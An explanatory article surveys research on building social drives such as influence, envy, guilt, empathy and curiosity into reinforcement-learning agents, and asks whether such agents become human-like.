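# Would artificial agents with built-in social drives develop human-like minds?

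## What is a built-in social drive, and what is a human-like mind?

A social drive is a source of motivation that depends on other individuals' company, welfare, attention or good opinion. Humans have several. Some researchers build such drives into artificial agents, so far mostly in small simulated worlds. A few propose doing the same in far more capable systems, because an AI that cared about people roughly as people care about each other might be safer. People disagree about whether such an agent would come to think and care as humans do. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because "drive" and "human-like" each cover several things, and an agent could have some of them without the others.

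### Learning from reward in a world with two boxes

Most work on drives in machines uses reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which an agent changes its behaviour to obtain more of a numerical reward. The agent has to discover which actions bring reward by trying them, without being told which action is right. Sutton and Barto, who wrote the standard textbook, stress that the reward may come long after the action that earned it.

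In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues built a six-by-six grid world with some barriers and a box in each of two corners. The agent can move north, south, east or west, open a box, or eat. A closed box holds food. Once the agent opens it, the food stays for one time step and then escapes, so the agent must eat right after opening the box. An open box has a one-in-ten chance of closing again at each step. At each step, a reward function also assigns a number to the agent's situation, for instance 0.5 when it has just eaten and both boxes are open, or −0.05 when it is hungry and both boxes are shut.

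From these numbers the agent works out a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. This agent does so with a table. For every pairing of a situation with an action, the table holds an estimate of the total reward that will follow, with later reward counting for a little less. After each action the agent revises one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (reward + 0.99 × best estimate in the next situation)

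The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much each experience changes the estimate. Because each entry is updated using the one that follows it, high estimates spread backwards through the table, first to eating, then to opening a box, then to walking across the grid. Sutton and Barto call this long-run estimate value, as opposed to reward. A step through a gap in the barrier earns no reward itself but can still have a high value. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally it acts at random so that it can find better actions.

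### What makes a reward intrinsic, and what makes it social

Singh and colleagues looked for the reward function that would lead such an agent to eat the most food in its lifetime. They tested 54,000 alternatives to the obvious choice, which is to reward only eating. In one version of the experiment, they kept the boxes empty for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps. The best function in that version rewarded eating, but it also penalized hunger less beside a half-open box (−0.01) than in any other situation (−0.05). The agent therefore spent the first half of its life opening boxes and learning its way around, so it was ready when the food came. An agent with the best food-only reward mostly stayed near one box and waited for it to close. Other reward functions led agents to keep the boxes open even more of the time, but those agents did not stop to eat.

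The reward for eating is extrinsic because it is given for success at a task set by the environment or the designer, while the reward for opening boxes is intrinsic. An intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience, or from its relation to others, whether or not any external task gets done. The idea comes from psychology. In 1950 Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without any external reward. Chentanez, Barto and Singh (2004), in an earlier paper also called *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, define such behaviour as done for its own sake rather than as a step towards a practical goal. But every reward signal in an animal, including the one for food, arises inside the animal, so "intrinsic" can't just mean "internal". Singh and colleagues conclude that no computational feature cleanly separates the two kinds of reward,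 and that rewarding behaviours differ in how directly they lead to success.

A built-in social drive is a liking for company that does not depend on others having brought food or other rewards in the past. An animal without one might still seek out others because they have fed it. The psychologist Clark Hull held that all motivation starts from bodily needs such as hunger and pain, and that animals seek anything else only because they have learned to associate it with relief from those needs. Most psychologists rejected this explanation for curiosity. Children explore too soon after birth to have learned that exploring leads to milk, and exploring stays appealing without further pairing with food, whereas a learned substitute loses its appeal.

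It can be hard to tell an innate drive from a learned strategy. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who hopes to reverse-engineer human social instincts for use in AI, offers a rule of thumb in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*. He suggests that people vary a good deal in their innate drives, as they do in sensitivity to pain, while nearly everyone learns the same useful strategies, such as scratching an itch with the fingernails. On that basis, he considers the wish to feel liked an innate drive. The rule is suggestive at best, since upbringing also makes people differ.

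Suppose the grid also contains a second agent. If the designer adds 0.2 to the first agent's reward whenever the second one eats, the first has a social drive, because its reward depends on how another agent is doing. If the second agent only gets in the way, the first may still learn a lot about it without having a social drive. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) draws the same distinction between two real designs. Jaques and colleagues (2019) rewarded agents for their causal effect on what other agents did. The empowerment agents in the 2026 paper seek control over their own future, and other agents enter the calculation only as a kind of structured interference.

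A social drive doesn't have to be kind under this definition. Jaques's agents collect their reward whether their influence helps or harms. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), each agent puts a weight on what happens to the others, and the weight can be positive (altruism), zero (selfishness) or negative (spite). An agent with a negative weight gains when others lose, so spite is a social drive too. A social drive also doesn't have to dominate. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) combines a social reward with an environmental one, and its agents drew significantly less reward from the social part than from the environmental part.

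In *Social Motivations* (September 2025), Frank Förster, who works on human-robot interaction, argues that researchers have explored social motivation too little. Following the philosopher Marion Godman, he defines it as whatever makes social experience, and joint action in particular, rewarding in itself, regardless of the participants' other goals. He points out that machine learning usually sorts intrinsic motivation into surprise, novelty and gaining competence, all of which aim at learning something. Social motivation seems to have a different purpose, which is to start joint activities and keep them going. As evidence that it exists, he cites experiments by Carr and Walton in which mere cues of working together made people more interested in a hard task, even when they were physically apart.

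The piece is an unpublished two-page workshop abstract, and Förster himself calls it something of a provocation, but it describes fairly well how researchers survey the field. *What is Intrinsic Motivation?* (Oudeyer and Kaplan, 2007) tied the concept to exploration and curiosity. A year after Förster's complaint, Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, set out to review curiosity, learning progress, information gain, skill discovery and empowerment, and treated cooperation as something that might emerge from such rewards. *From Language to Drives* (2026), which is about robots, still gives curiosity, competence and learning progress as its examples. It is fair to call social rewards neglected, but they do exist. Jaques and colleagues used one in 2019, and Nguyen, Le and colleagues later modelled theirs on the human urge to meet and understand one another.

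### Reward, desire and ability

The reward a designer writes, what the agent comes to want, and what it becomes able to do are separate things, and much confusion comes from treating them as the same.

The built-in part of hunger is small, just some circuitry that produces a reward when a hungry person eats. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes insists that the reward is the signal in the brain, and that cheese is only something that tends to set off that signal in a hungry mouse. Nothing in the circuitry refers to cooking. But a child who hangs around the kitchen before dinner will repeatedly have cooking in mind just before a reward arrives, and on Byrnes's account whatever idea was active at that moment comes to seem good as an end in itself. After enough dinners she has a learned desire to cook, even on days when she isn't hungry. She has also acquired abilities, such as using a knife well, smelling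 when onions are about to burn, and remembering which friends can't stand coriander.

Her brother may feel the same hunger and hate cooking. If she stops enjoying cooking, she will still know how to dice an onion. Someone who knows only that she loves to cook can't tell how she came to love it. The cause could have been hunger, curiosity or compliments from dinner guests.

Byrnes adds that a learner soon drops a desire that stops predicting rewards. He is describing brains, which never stop learning. If developers train an agent once and then stop its learning, its desires stay the same regardless of the results of acting on them.

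In the grid, the 0.2 for a neighbour's meal is the reward. The agent might then learn to value standing near the neighbour's favourite box highly, and that value is about the closest thing to a desire that a lookup table can have. It might also learn to predict where the neighbour will go next. The designer chose only the 0.2, and everything else depends on the agent's world, its experience there, and how it learns.

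The ability that matters most for what follows is theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and feelings to others and to predict their behaviour from them. A cook who knows that the soup contains chicken stock, and that her vegetarian guest believes it doesn't, can predict that the guest will eat it. She can use the prediction to warn him or to trick him, so theory of mind is not evidence of good will. It isn't evidence of a social drive either, because an agent can have other reasons to work out what others know. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's hand except their own, an agent rewarded only for the score still has reason to work out what its partners know. A social drive might nonetheless make the ability easier to acquire. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), citing developmental research,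 gives social motivation a central role in the emergence of theory of mind, on the grounds that it steers attention towards socially relevant information.

### Five ways to be human-like

"Human-like" has no agreed definition. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, trace part of the dispute to people comparing different levels of a system. They borrow from the vision scientist David Marr, who separated the problem a system solves, the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and the physical stuff that carries them out. A machine can resemble a human at one of these levels and at no other. For agents with drives it helps to distinguish five senses:

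1. Behaviour. In a given situation the agent does what people do: it shares, it comforts, it keeps a promise.
2. Pattern of abilities and errors. What people find easy, the agent finds easy, and it goes wrong where they go wrong.
3. Course of development. The agent acquires its abilities in roughly the order that children do, and from similar kinds of experience.
4. Internal processing. The agent reaches its answers through representations and steps like those in a human mind.
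5. Motives. The agent wants the sorts of things people want, and wants them for their own sake.

Ying and colleagues, who study behaviour, treat the first two together. They should be separate here because two agents can both hand over the food and then fail in different ways when the situation gets harder. Errors can also suggest which age or species an agent resembles. *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment*, which collected data from children in a virtual testbed, describes a hypothetical AI whose mistakes resemble those of six-year-olds, chimpanzees or pigeons.

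The list leaves out observers' impressions because people can respond to a machine as they would to a person whatever the answers to the five questions are. ELIZA, a chatbot of the 1960s, drew such responses by spotting keywords and imitating a therapist's manner of speaking. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) takes up Henry Shevlin's distinction between a system's human-like features and the responses it draws from its users.

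A large language model can be human-like in one sense and much less so in another. It can answer exam questions as a very able person would, yet judge ordinary human situations differently from most people. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 of these models on 258 psychology experiments about everyday reasoning. Many of the questions have no correct answer, such as who is to blame when several people together bring about a bad outcome. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best models' average answers matched people's at 0.59 in the text experiments, while two halves of the human sample matched each other at 0.93. Yet models of this kind get close to full marks on standard mathematics and coding tests, and their scores on those tests have risen much faster than their fit to human judgment.

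Even a perfect match would have settled only the first two senses. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) calls the inference from human-level performance to human-like mechanisms the "ascription fallacy", and the philosopher Ned Block argued in 1981 that a system could produce human-like output without genuine thought. Motives are at least as hard to infer from behaviour. One agent might feed its neighbour because the neighbour's meal is itself rewarding, and another because fed neighbours later return the favour, but the two may behave identically until neighbours stop returning it.

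People also vary. When Ying and colleagues gave 117 participants questions from nine AI tests, mostly about social and moral matters, the participants agreed with the official answer only 69.7% of the time on average. The standard of comparison is therefore the range of variation among people, and an agent counts as human-like in some respect if it falls inside that range.

One possible answer is convergence, in which an agent that has social drives enough like ours and grows up among others ends up within the human distribution in all five senses. Another is divergence, in which the same reward, in a different body with a different way of learning, leads to desires and habits of thought that no human has. Convergence might also hold in only some senses. For example, theory of mind could arise in anything that has to predict people, while motives and development differ from ours. Any evidence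 for convergence needs a control, an otherwise identical agent without the social drive. If that agent becomes just as human-like, the drive was not responsible.

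## How can a social drive be written as a reward?

To compare an agent that has a social drive with an otherwise identical one that lacks it, researchers must first write the drive as a number. Most designers add a weighted social term to the agent's ordinary task reward, but they disagree about what that term should measure. The choice also determines how much the agent must know about others, because a reward for a neighbour's welfare is no use to an agent that can't tell how the neighbour is doing.

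Researchers have tried several of these terms in two simulated games, Cleanup and Harvest. Both are social dilemmas, situations in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. Five agents collect apples worth one point each. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and a patch stripped bare never recovers. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from a river, which earns no points. In both games, an agent can give up one point to make another lose 50.

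### Influence over what others do

Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which came out at a conference the following year, rewarded agents for changing what other agents do. Take an agent that has just moved and a partner that is about to. To compute the reward, the program swaps in the other moves the agent might have made and works out how the partner would probably have responded to each. It then averages these responses, giving more weight to the moves the agent was more likely to make. The average describes how the partner would behave if it took no account of the agent. The further the partner's real response lies from that average, the larger the reward:

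influence = Σ p(a | agent's move) × ln [ p(a | agent's move) / p(a on average) ]

Here *a* stands for each of the partner's possible actions. Suppose the partner can go left or right. After the agent's move, it goes left with probability 0.9, but the average over all the moves the agent could have made is 0.5. The reward is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37 nats (a nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms). The reward would be zero if the partner went left with probability 0.9 whatever the agent did. It would be 0.37 again if the agent's move had instead made the partner go right with probability 0.9.

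The drive helped in practice. Groups of ordinary agents finished training with a joint score of 89 in Cleanup and 485 in Harvest, while groups that included influence-seeking agents reached 190 and 1,073. One influence-seeker in Cleanup learned to walk only when it was heading for an apple. Another agent, which couldn't see that part of the orchard, could tell from the influence-seeker's movements whether there were apples there, and changed course accordingly. Jaques and colleagues compare this to the waggle dance of bees.

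They also built a small test in which one agent is trapped in a box while another can either open the box or keep eating from an endless supply of apples. The ordinary agent never opened the box, while the influence-seeking agent opened it in 88% of trials. The influence-seeking agent's reward depended on how much the prisoner's behaviour changed, not on whether the prisoner benefited, so it could presumably also earn some reward by locking a free agent in.

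Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be uncooperative and that the outcome may depend on the game and the weights. They searched over many settings and reported those with the highest group score, so the experiments are better evidence that an influence drive can support cooperation than that it usually will. As a safeguard, they tried rewarding only influence gained by sending messages. A listener seeking only apples has no reason to act on a message unless it is useful. Across 100 training conditions, agents that others influenced more did earn more apples, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. But these agents met repeatedly, so listeners would have learned to ignore a liar, whereas lying might benefit the sender in a one-off encounter.

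### Envy and guilt

In the dictator game, a standard experiment in economics, one person decides how to divide a sum of money with an anonymous stranger. Most people give away between 10% and 50%. In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt explained such behaviour by supposing that people dislike unequal outcomes, and dislike being behind more than being ahead. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned the theory into a reward:

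reward = own points − α/(N − 1) × (total by which others are ahead) − β/(N − 1) × (total by which others are behind)

N is the number of agents, α is the weight on envy and β is the weight on guilt. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With these weights, if two agents earn 2 and 6 points, the first receives a reward of 2 − 5 × 4 = −18 and the second 6 − 0.05 × 4 = 5.8. The first agent therefore has a strong reason to fine the second. The fine would take 1 point from the first agent and 50 from the second, leaving them with 1 and −44. The first agent's reward would rise from −18 to 1 − 0.05 × 45 = −1.25, although it would have lost a point and gained no apples.

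Because agents pick apples at different moments, the program compares running totals in which each apple counts for less over time. It shows every agent the totals for all five players.

Guilt helped mainly in Cleanup, and envy in Harvest. In Cleanup, groups of five guilt-prone agents settled into a pattern where two of them regularly cleaned the river. Envy did no good there, since fining somebody doesn't clear any waste. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent among five could protect the orchard by fining those who picked too much. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the social term, the benefit disappeared. They think the term acts as an early warning. An agent that overharvests gains now and loses much later, which makes the connection hard to learn, whereas the penalty for inequality comes at once.

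With this solution, the group in Harvest lost a huge share of its reward to fines. In a separate test, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer neighbour's apples even though they got nothing for it. Guilt wasted less reward, but guilty agents were easy to exploit, and guilt worked only when most of the group had it. The weights came from a search for the values that worked best in these games, not from measurements of how envious or guilty people are. The evidence that people mind being behind more than being ahead is also mixed.

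### A preferred split

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the two weights with a single preference. Psychologists call it social value orientation, meaning how someone likes to divide things between themselves and others. McKee and colleagues express it as an angle:

angle = arctan (others' average reward / own reward)

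reward = own reward − w × |preferred angle − actual angle|

An agent's preferred angle sets its target for how rewards are split. At 0° the agent gets everything, at 45° everyone gets an equal share, and at 90° everything goes to the others. When two agents earn 2 and 6, the angle is about 72° for the poorer agent and 18° for the richer one. Each is about 27° from an even split, so an agent with a preferred angle of 45° is penalized equally for being ahead or behind. The agent still needs to know what everyone earns.

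McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or a variant of Harvest. Equality in the table ranges from 0, when one agent gets everything, to 1, when all get the same.

| Population | Harvest: total | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: total | Cleanup: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All selfish (0°) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All even-handed (45°) | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
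| All altruistic (90°) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The pure altruists earned a lot as a group but divided it unequally. Even when every agent wants the others to have the apples, some agent has to eat them, so a few specialised in eating while the rest worked for the group. Jaques and colleagues found the same problem when they rewarded agents for the group's total. In every one of their Cleanup runs that scored above 20, at least one agent earned nothing.

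Mixed populations mostly avoided this. Their agents with higher angles cleaned more, were more likely to spare the last apple in a patch, and left for the river before the orchard ran out. They still behaved somewhat more selfishly than their preferred angles suggest. So the number in the reward is only a rough guide to how an agent will act, and the same number can produce an agent that serves others in one population and one that treats them fairly in another. A follow-up, *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023), examined whether mixed preferences prepare agents for partners they have never met.

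### Sharing another's hunger

Capuchin monkeys on either side of a mesh will share food when only one of them has any. Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, built a minimal version of that experiment, and extended it six months later in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025). Their agents have bodies with an energy level to maintain. An agent's reward is proportional to the fall in its drive D, which measures how far things are from a healthy state. To make one agent care about another, Yoshida and Man add the partner's drive to its own at half weight:

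D = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive

In the simplest game, each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a one-in-ten chance of becoming low at each step. The drive, D, is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. The agent with the food can eat it or pass it to its partner. Eating when hungry lowers D by about 2.9, and feeding a hungry partner lowers it by about 1.5. The game ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

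Yoshida and Man wanted to separate knowing about a partner's need from caring about it. Agents that could see the partner's energy but had no coupling rarely shared food, and their games ended about as early as those of agents with neither sight nor coupling. Coupled agents kept both agents going in games of up to 2,000 steps. Those that couldn't see the partner's energy passed food all the time to be safe, while those that could see it passed food when the partner was hungry.

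Knowledge alone achieved nothing in this game because, under its rules, passing food never improves the giver's own energy. A later game is more informative because it gives even a selfish agent some reason to help. Two agents roam a field, and either may have an accident that leaves it unable to move until the other brings food, so each has an interest in keeping its future rescuer alive. Coupled agents learned to help, but uncoupled agents never did. However, an accident happened only about once in 1,000 steps, so the uncoupled agents may have had too little experience to discover that helping could benefit them.

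Coupling can also lead agents to help their partners badly. In a version with a sliding scale of energy, too much food is as bad as too little. Coupled agents that couldn't see the partner's energy level fed the partner at all sorts of times, and its condition swung widely.

### Keeping options open

Another family of rewards concerns what an agent is able to do, whatever it happens to want. Empowerment measures how much an agent's actions can affect its own future:

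empowerment = the maximum, over all ways of choosing actions, of I(actions; future state)

I stands for mutual information, which here measures how much one could learn about the future state from knowing the actions. An agent that can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes has an empowerment of 3 bits. If all its actions lead to the same outcome, its empowerment is zero. The influence reward is closely related, because over many steps it amounts to the mutual information between an agent's actions and its partner's.

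*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, by Tristan Shah and colleagues, compares egoistic agents, which choose actions that increase their own empowerment, with altruistic agents, which choose actions that increase another agent's. In one system, each agent controls a motor at the hinge of a pendulum, and an elastic tendon joins the two pendulums. When both agents are egoistic and one has a much stronger motor, the stronger agent swings its pendulum upright and holds the other down. When the motors are about equally strong, both pendulums can end up upright, though each agent then generally has less empowerment than a dominant agent would. An altruistic agent can lift the pendulum of a partner too weak to get it upright alone.

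Another simulation used a flock of 125 agents. Under the usual flocking rules, they all end up heading the same way, and each loses nearly all control over its direction. Egoistic agents split into two streams heading in opposite directions, which kept their empowerment much higher. In another run, 99 altruistic agents served one leader. They lined up with each other, giving up their freedom of direction, while the leader travelled the opposite way.

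These agents don't learn. A program calculates each action from the equations of motion, so it needs a model of how every agent's movements affect the others. The designer also specifies which agent should be helped and which part of that agent's future counts, such as the angle of a pendulum.

An altruistic drive aimed at one person can hurt another, even when the reward contains no ill will. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines 106 layouts of a simulated world in which an assistant that maximised its user's empowerment reduced a bystander's. Having the assistant maximise the sum of both people's empowerment, as van der Heiden and colleagues proposed in 2020, helped the bystander in 52% of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It also lowered the user's reward. Because the harm occurred in all 106 layouts, these figures don't show how common it is.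 A person's freedom of action also isn't the same as their welfare, since someone about to fall asleep has few options but may be content.

### Getting to know a partner

An agent that rarely sees its partner has little chance of understanding it. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Social Motivation for Modelling Other Agents under Partial Observability in Decentralised Training*, therefore reward an agent for keeping others in view. They borrow from psychological research suggesting that people look harder for information about others when they feel they are losing control:

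reward = task reward + c × contact

c = ½ × [1 − tanh(15 × change in returns)] − 0.1 × ln p(partner's actual action)

Contact grows with the number of recent steps when the partner was visible. The function tanh rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1, so the first part of c is 0.5 when results are steady and approaches 1 when they drop sharply. The second part depends on how well the agent predicted its partner. With steady results, c is 0.51 if the agent gave the partner's actual move a 90% chance and 0.73 if the agent gave that move a 10% chance.

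In the main test, each of two agents must walk to a landmark of its own colour but can't see what colour it is, so it relies on a message from the other. One agent, the partner, behaves in a fixed way that the other, the learner, has to work out. The score is minus the agents' average distance from their goals. Learners with a component for predicting the partner scored −17.39 without the social reward and −16.64 with it, while their prediction error fell from 1.22 to 0.86. Most of the gain came from the partner, which got closer to its landmark because the learner sent it clearer messages. The social reward made almost no difference for learners without this component (−17.66 against −17.72).

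Nguyen and colleagues also tried rewards for novelty, surprise and causal influence. These scored between −17.26 and −17.18, so the contact reward did better than the influence reward in this game. Combining the two did best, at −16.53.

An agent may use its understanding for its own gain or in ways that also benefit its partner. In a second game, two agents gather apples, some of which are too heavy for one agent to pick alone. When the learner had a selfish partner and light apples were plentiful, the social reward helped it take more for itself. With an altruistic partner, both agents gained.

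### What the agents don't have to learn

Most of these artificial agents are given information that an infant doesn't get, such as a direct reading of how hungry its mother is or labels that mark which moving things are agents and which are objects. Agents with envy, guilt or a preferred split can see everyone's earnings. Yoshida and Man's first agents received the partner's energy level, or its effect on their own drive, directly from the simulation. In the basic version of the influence reward, the program uses the partner's own decision-making network to work out what the partner would have done.

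Researchers have been trying to remove this privileged access since 2018. In one version of their experiment, Jaques and colleagues gave each agent a network that learned to predict the others' next actions by watching them, and used those predictions to compute influence. These agents scored 392 in Cleanup, compared with 275 for the earlier inequity-averse agents, which could see everyone's earnings. In Harvest they scored lower than the inequity-averse agents, 588 compared with 750.

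Feelings are harder to observe than actions, so Yoshida and Man (2025) had agents infer them from outward expressions. In their simulation, each agent's energy level produces an expression, represented by five numbers. An agent can observe both its own energy and its own expression, so it can learn to estimate energy from expression. It then applies the same decoding to its partner's expression and adds the estimated need to its own drive. In a game where one agent had to carry food to another, pairs survived for about 2,800 steps when the carrier used a trained decoder both to estimate and to share its partner's need, and about 350 steps without the sharing.

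The result has two weaknesses. Carriers with an untrained decoder, which turns expressions into more or less arbitrary numbers, still kept their partners alive for nearly 1,200 steps, and Yoshida and Man have no firm explanation for this. The method also depends on every agent expressing its state in exactly the same way. That is a fair simplification for two monkeys of one species, but an artificial agent looking at a human face would have no reason to expect its own expressions, if it had any, to work like ours.

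Later work has taken other approaches. In *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, Victor Villin and Christos Dimitrakakis use agents' behavior to estimate what they want. If someone gives up an apple, watching them in a single group may not reveal whether they are generous or just dislike apples, but watching them in several groups can. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (October 2026) is about cooperation between agents that can't observe each other's rewards.

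Even in these designs, the programmer generally has to specify which things in the world are agents. Nguyen's agents, for example, get a signal whenever a partner is in view. Rewards for being understood or for having a good reputation need similar help. So do the Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward that Byrnes proposes, which depend on what an agent believes someone else is feeling.

In comparing artificial agents with humans, the information an agent is given matters as much as its reward. A child who wants company, or wants to please her mother, has to learn to read faces, voices and intentions, and much of her social understanding may come from that effort. An agent that receives its partner's hunger as a number can learn to share food without learning to recognize when its partner looks hungry.

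## Is curiosity enough to make an agent social?

An infant has to learn what its mother is feeling by paying attention to her, and something must motivate that attention. It could be a social drive or ordinary curiosity, a reward for novelty, surprise or learning that makes no reference to other agents. People move by themselves, react to what others do and keep doing new things, so a curious learner might seek them out because nothing else nearby is as interesting. In that case, designers wouldn't need to add a social reward. The opposing view is that pebbles or its own hands can keep a curious agent occupied, and that only a separate social reward will make it reliably social.

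Simulations have produced evidence for both views. What counts as social behaviour also differs considerably between simulations, from setting off a caregiver's games to swimming with familiar fish.

### A virtual infant with a playful caregiver

In *Developmental Curiosity and Social Interaction in Virtual Agents*, Doyle, Shader and colleagues (2023) put a virtual infant in a closed room with two balls and a caregiver. The infant can turn, move about and swing its arms. A script controls the caregiver, which begins each episode by watching the infant. If the infant faces something and holds an arm out towards it for five time steps, the script counts this as pointing and starts a game. Pointing at the caregiver starts hide-and-seek, in which the caregiver keeps moving behind the infant's back. If the infant points at the pink ball, the caregiver rolls it over to the infant. If it points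 at the green ball, the caregiver repeatedly fetches the ball and throws it around the room. If the infant never points, the caregiver just watches for the whole 200-second episode.

The infant's only reward is a curiosity signal, with no added reward for playing. Doyle and colleagues compared five of these signals, training three infants on each for 20 million steps. Most of the signals rely on a network that learns to predict what the infant will observe next. The novelty signal instead uses a network that learns to copy the output of a second network, whose random settings never change. The first network copies badly when an observation is unfamiliar, so the size of its error measures novelty. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the infant started each game.

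| What earns the reward | Hide-and-seek | Rolled ball | Thrown ball | Any game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random movement) | 30 | 9 | 0 | 39 |
| Surprise: a wrong prediction | 7 | 64 | 2 | 73 |
| Uncertainty: ten predictors disagree | 38 | 35 | 14 | 87 |
| Novelty: an unfamiliar observation | 15 | 53 | 23 | 91 |
| Progress since an earlier version of the predictor | 23 | 14 | 4 | 42 |
| Progress over a running average of past versions | 7 | 3 | 4 | 14 |

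Rewards for novelty and uncertainty clearly worked. Infants with these rewards also explored the room most widely, and their predictors worked well in situations that other infants had met. Surprise worked less well than its total suggests. Infants rewarded for it spent most of the rolling game knocking the ball between their own arms, because its path stayed hard to predict however long they practised. Researchers call this the white-noise problem, since an agent that seeks surprise could also stare forever at a screen of static. One version of a reward for progress started fewer games than random movement did, even though such a reward should avoid the white-noise problem because nobody gets better at predicting static.

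Doyle and colleagues conclude that basic social interaction can arise without a social reward. It is less clear whether the infants were interested in the caregiver itself. Novelty-seeking infants started hide-and-seek, the one game that requires pointing at the caregiver, half as often as randomly moving infants did. They mostly used the caregiver to set a ball in motion. They might have been just as interested in a machine that threw balls on request, but the experiment didn't include one.

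The same curiosity could lead an infant towards its caregiver or its own body, depending on how the caregiver behaved. In a second experiment, Doyle and colleagues gave infants the uncertainty reward and varied how often the caregiver responded, from 1% of episodes to 99%. When the caregiver rarely responded, the infants mostly explored their own bodies. Infants with an attentive caregiver met more difficult scenes and became better at predicting the caregiver and the balls in them, with little loss of accuracy in quieter scenes.

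### Artificial fish and chicks

Curiosity might also explain why animals become attached to familiar companions, although one would expect a curious animal to prefer strangers. Justin Wood's laboratory at Indiana University has studied this with artificial animals that learn from virtual camera images.

In *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents*, Lee, Wood and Wood (2021) put ten agents with bird-like bodies in a white room. Each agent learned to predict how its view would change after its own actions, and earned a reward proportional to its prediction error, minus a small penalty for moving. After 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps each, Lee and colleagues switched off the learning and measured how closely the agents clustered. They divided the average distance between nearest neighbours by the distance expected by chance, so a score near 1 means the agents were scattered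 and one near 0 means they were packed together. The trained agents scored 0.22, compared with about 0.85 for agents that moved at random.

Lee and colleagues then moved to a more realistic landscape and added two controls. Agents raised together there clustered, with a score of 0.40. Agents raised alone scored 1.19 when they met others, slightly farther apart than chance would predict. Agents raised together but with a tenth of the usual curiosity reward didn't cluster either. The second control is harder to interpret, because the penalty for moving stayed the same and may have cancelled out the small reward that remained.

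In *Parallel development of social preferences in fish and machines*, McGraw, Lee and Wood (2023) recreated a 2004 zebrafish experiment with artificial fish. The real fish grew up for several months with companions of one of two pigment types, and afterwards preferred that type regardless of their own. The researchers raised four orange and four blue artificial fish in separate white tanks, with curiosity as their only reward, and then froze their learning. Each fish then had 1,000 trials in a tank with an orange shoal on one side and a blue one on the other. On average, the fish spent 85.9% of their time near the colour they had grown up with, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Five of the eight spent more than 90% of their time there, and the other three spent 55% to 63%. When all eight shared a tank, they separated by colour.

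The fish experiment had no group raised alone and no group with a different reward, so the case for curiosity depends partly on the earlier controls. Both papers give the same explanation for the result. In a bare tank, the other fish are the hardest things to predict, so a curious fish learns to approach them. Once its learning stops, it keeps approaching them even though this no longer brings any reward. If the learning continued, the fish would go on looking for unpredictable things, and McGraw and colleagues acknowledge that it would probably not develop a preference for its own group. Many animals form lasting attachments during a short period early in life, so it is reasonable to limit learning to an early window, but this means that curiosity alone does not explain the fish's lasting preference for their companions.

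Imprinting, in which a young bird becomes attached to something it sees soon after hatching, gives a more direct test. Lee and colleagues raised agents alone with a single object that moved around the room at random. The agents later spent more time near that object than near one of a different colour or shape. The object didn't respond to the agent, so this kind of attachment doesn't require a social partner. *Imprinting in autonomous artificial agents using deep reinforcement learning*, a workshop abstract by Lee, Wood and Wood, also reports imprinting in agents raised together.

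Real chicks imprint much more reliably. *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (Pak, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared them with 312 artificial agents in virtual copies of the chicks' chambers. Each chick hatched in darkness and lived alone for a week with one object rocking back and forth on a screen. When tested with the object on one screen and another screen blank, the chicks spent 88% of their time by the object, and all of them had imprinted. The agents averaged 59%, and only 37% of them had imprinted. The agents' results depended on their curiosity signal. Agents rewarded for errors in predicting the results of their own actions averaged 67%, agents with the novelty signal that Doyle and colleagues used averaged 59%, and agents rewarded for views that differed from earlier ones averaged 50%, which is chance.

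The gap widened when Pak and colleagues showed the object from new angles beside an unfamiliar one. In this test, 87% of the chicks still recognised their object, compared with 5% of the agents. The unfamiliar object, which was closer to the original view pixel by pixel, was preferred by 21% of the agents.

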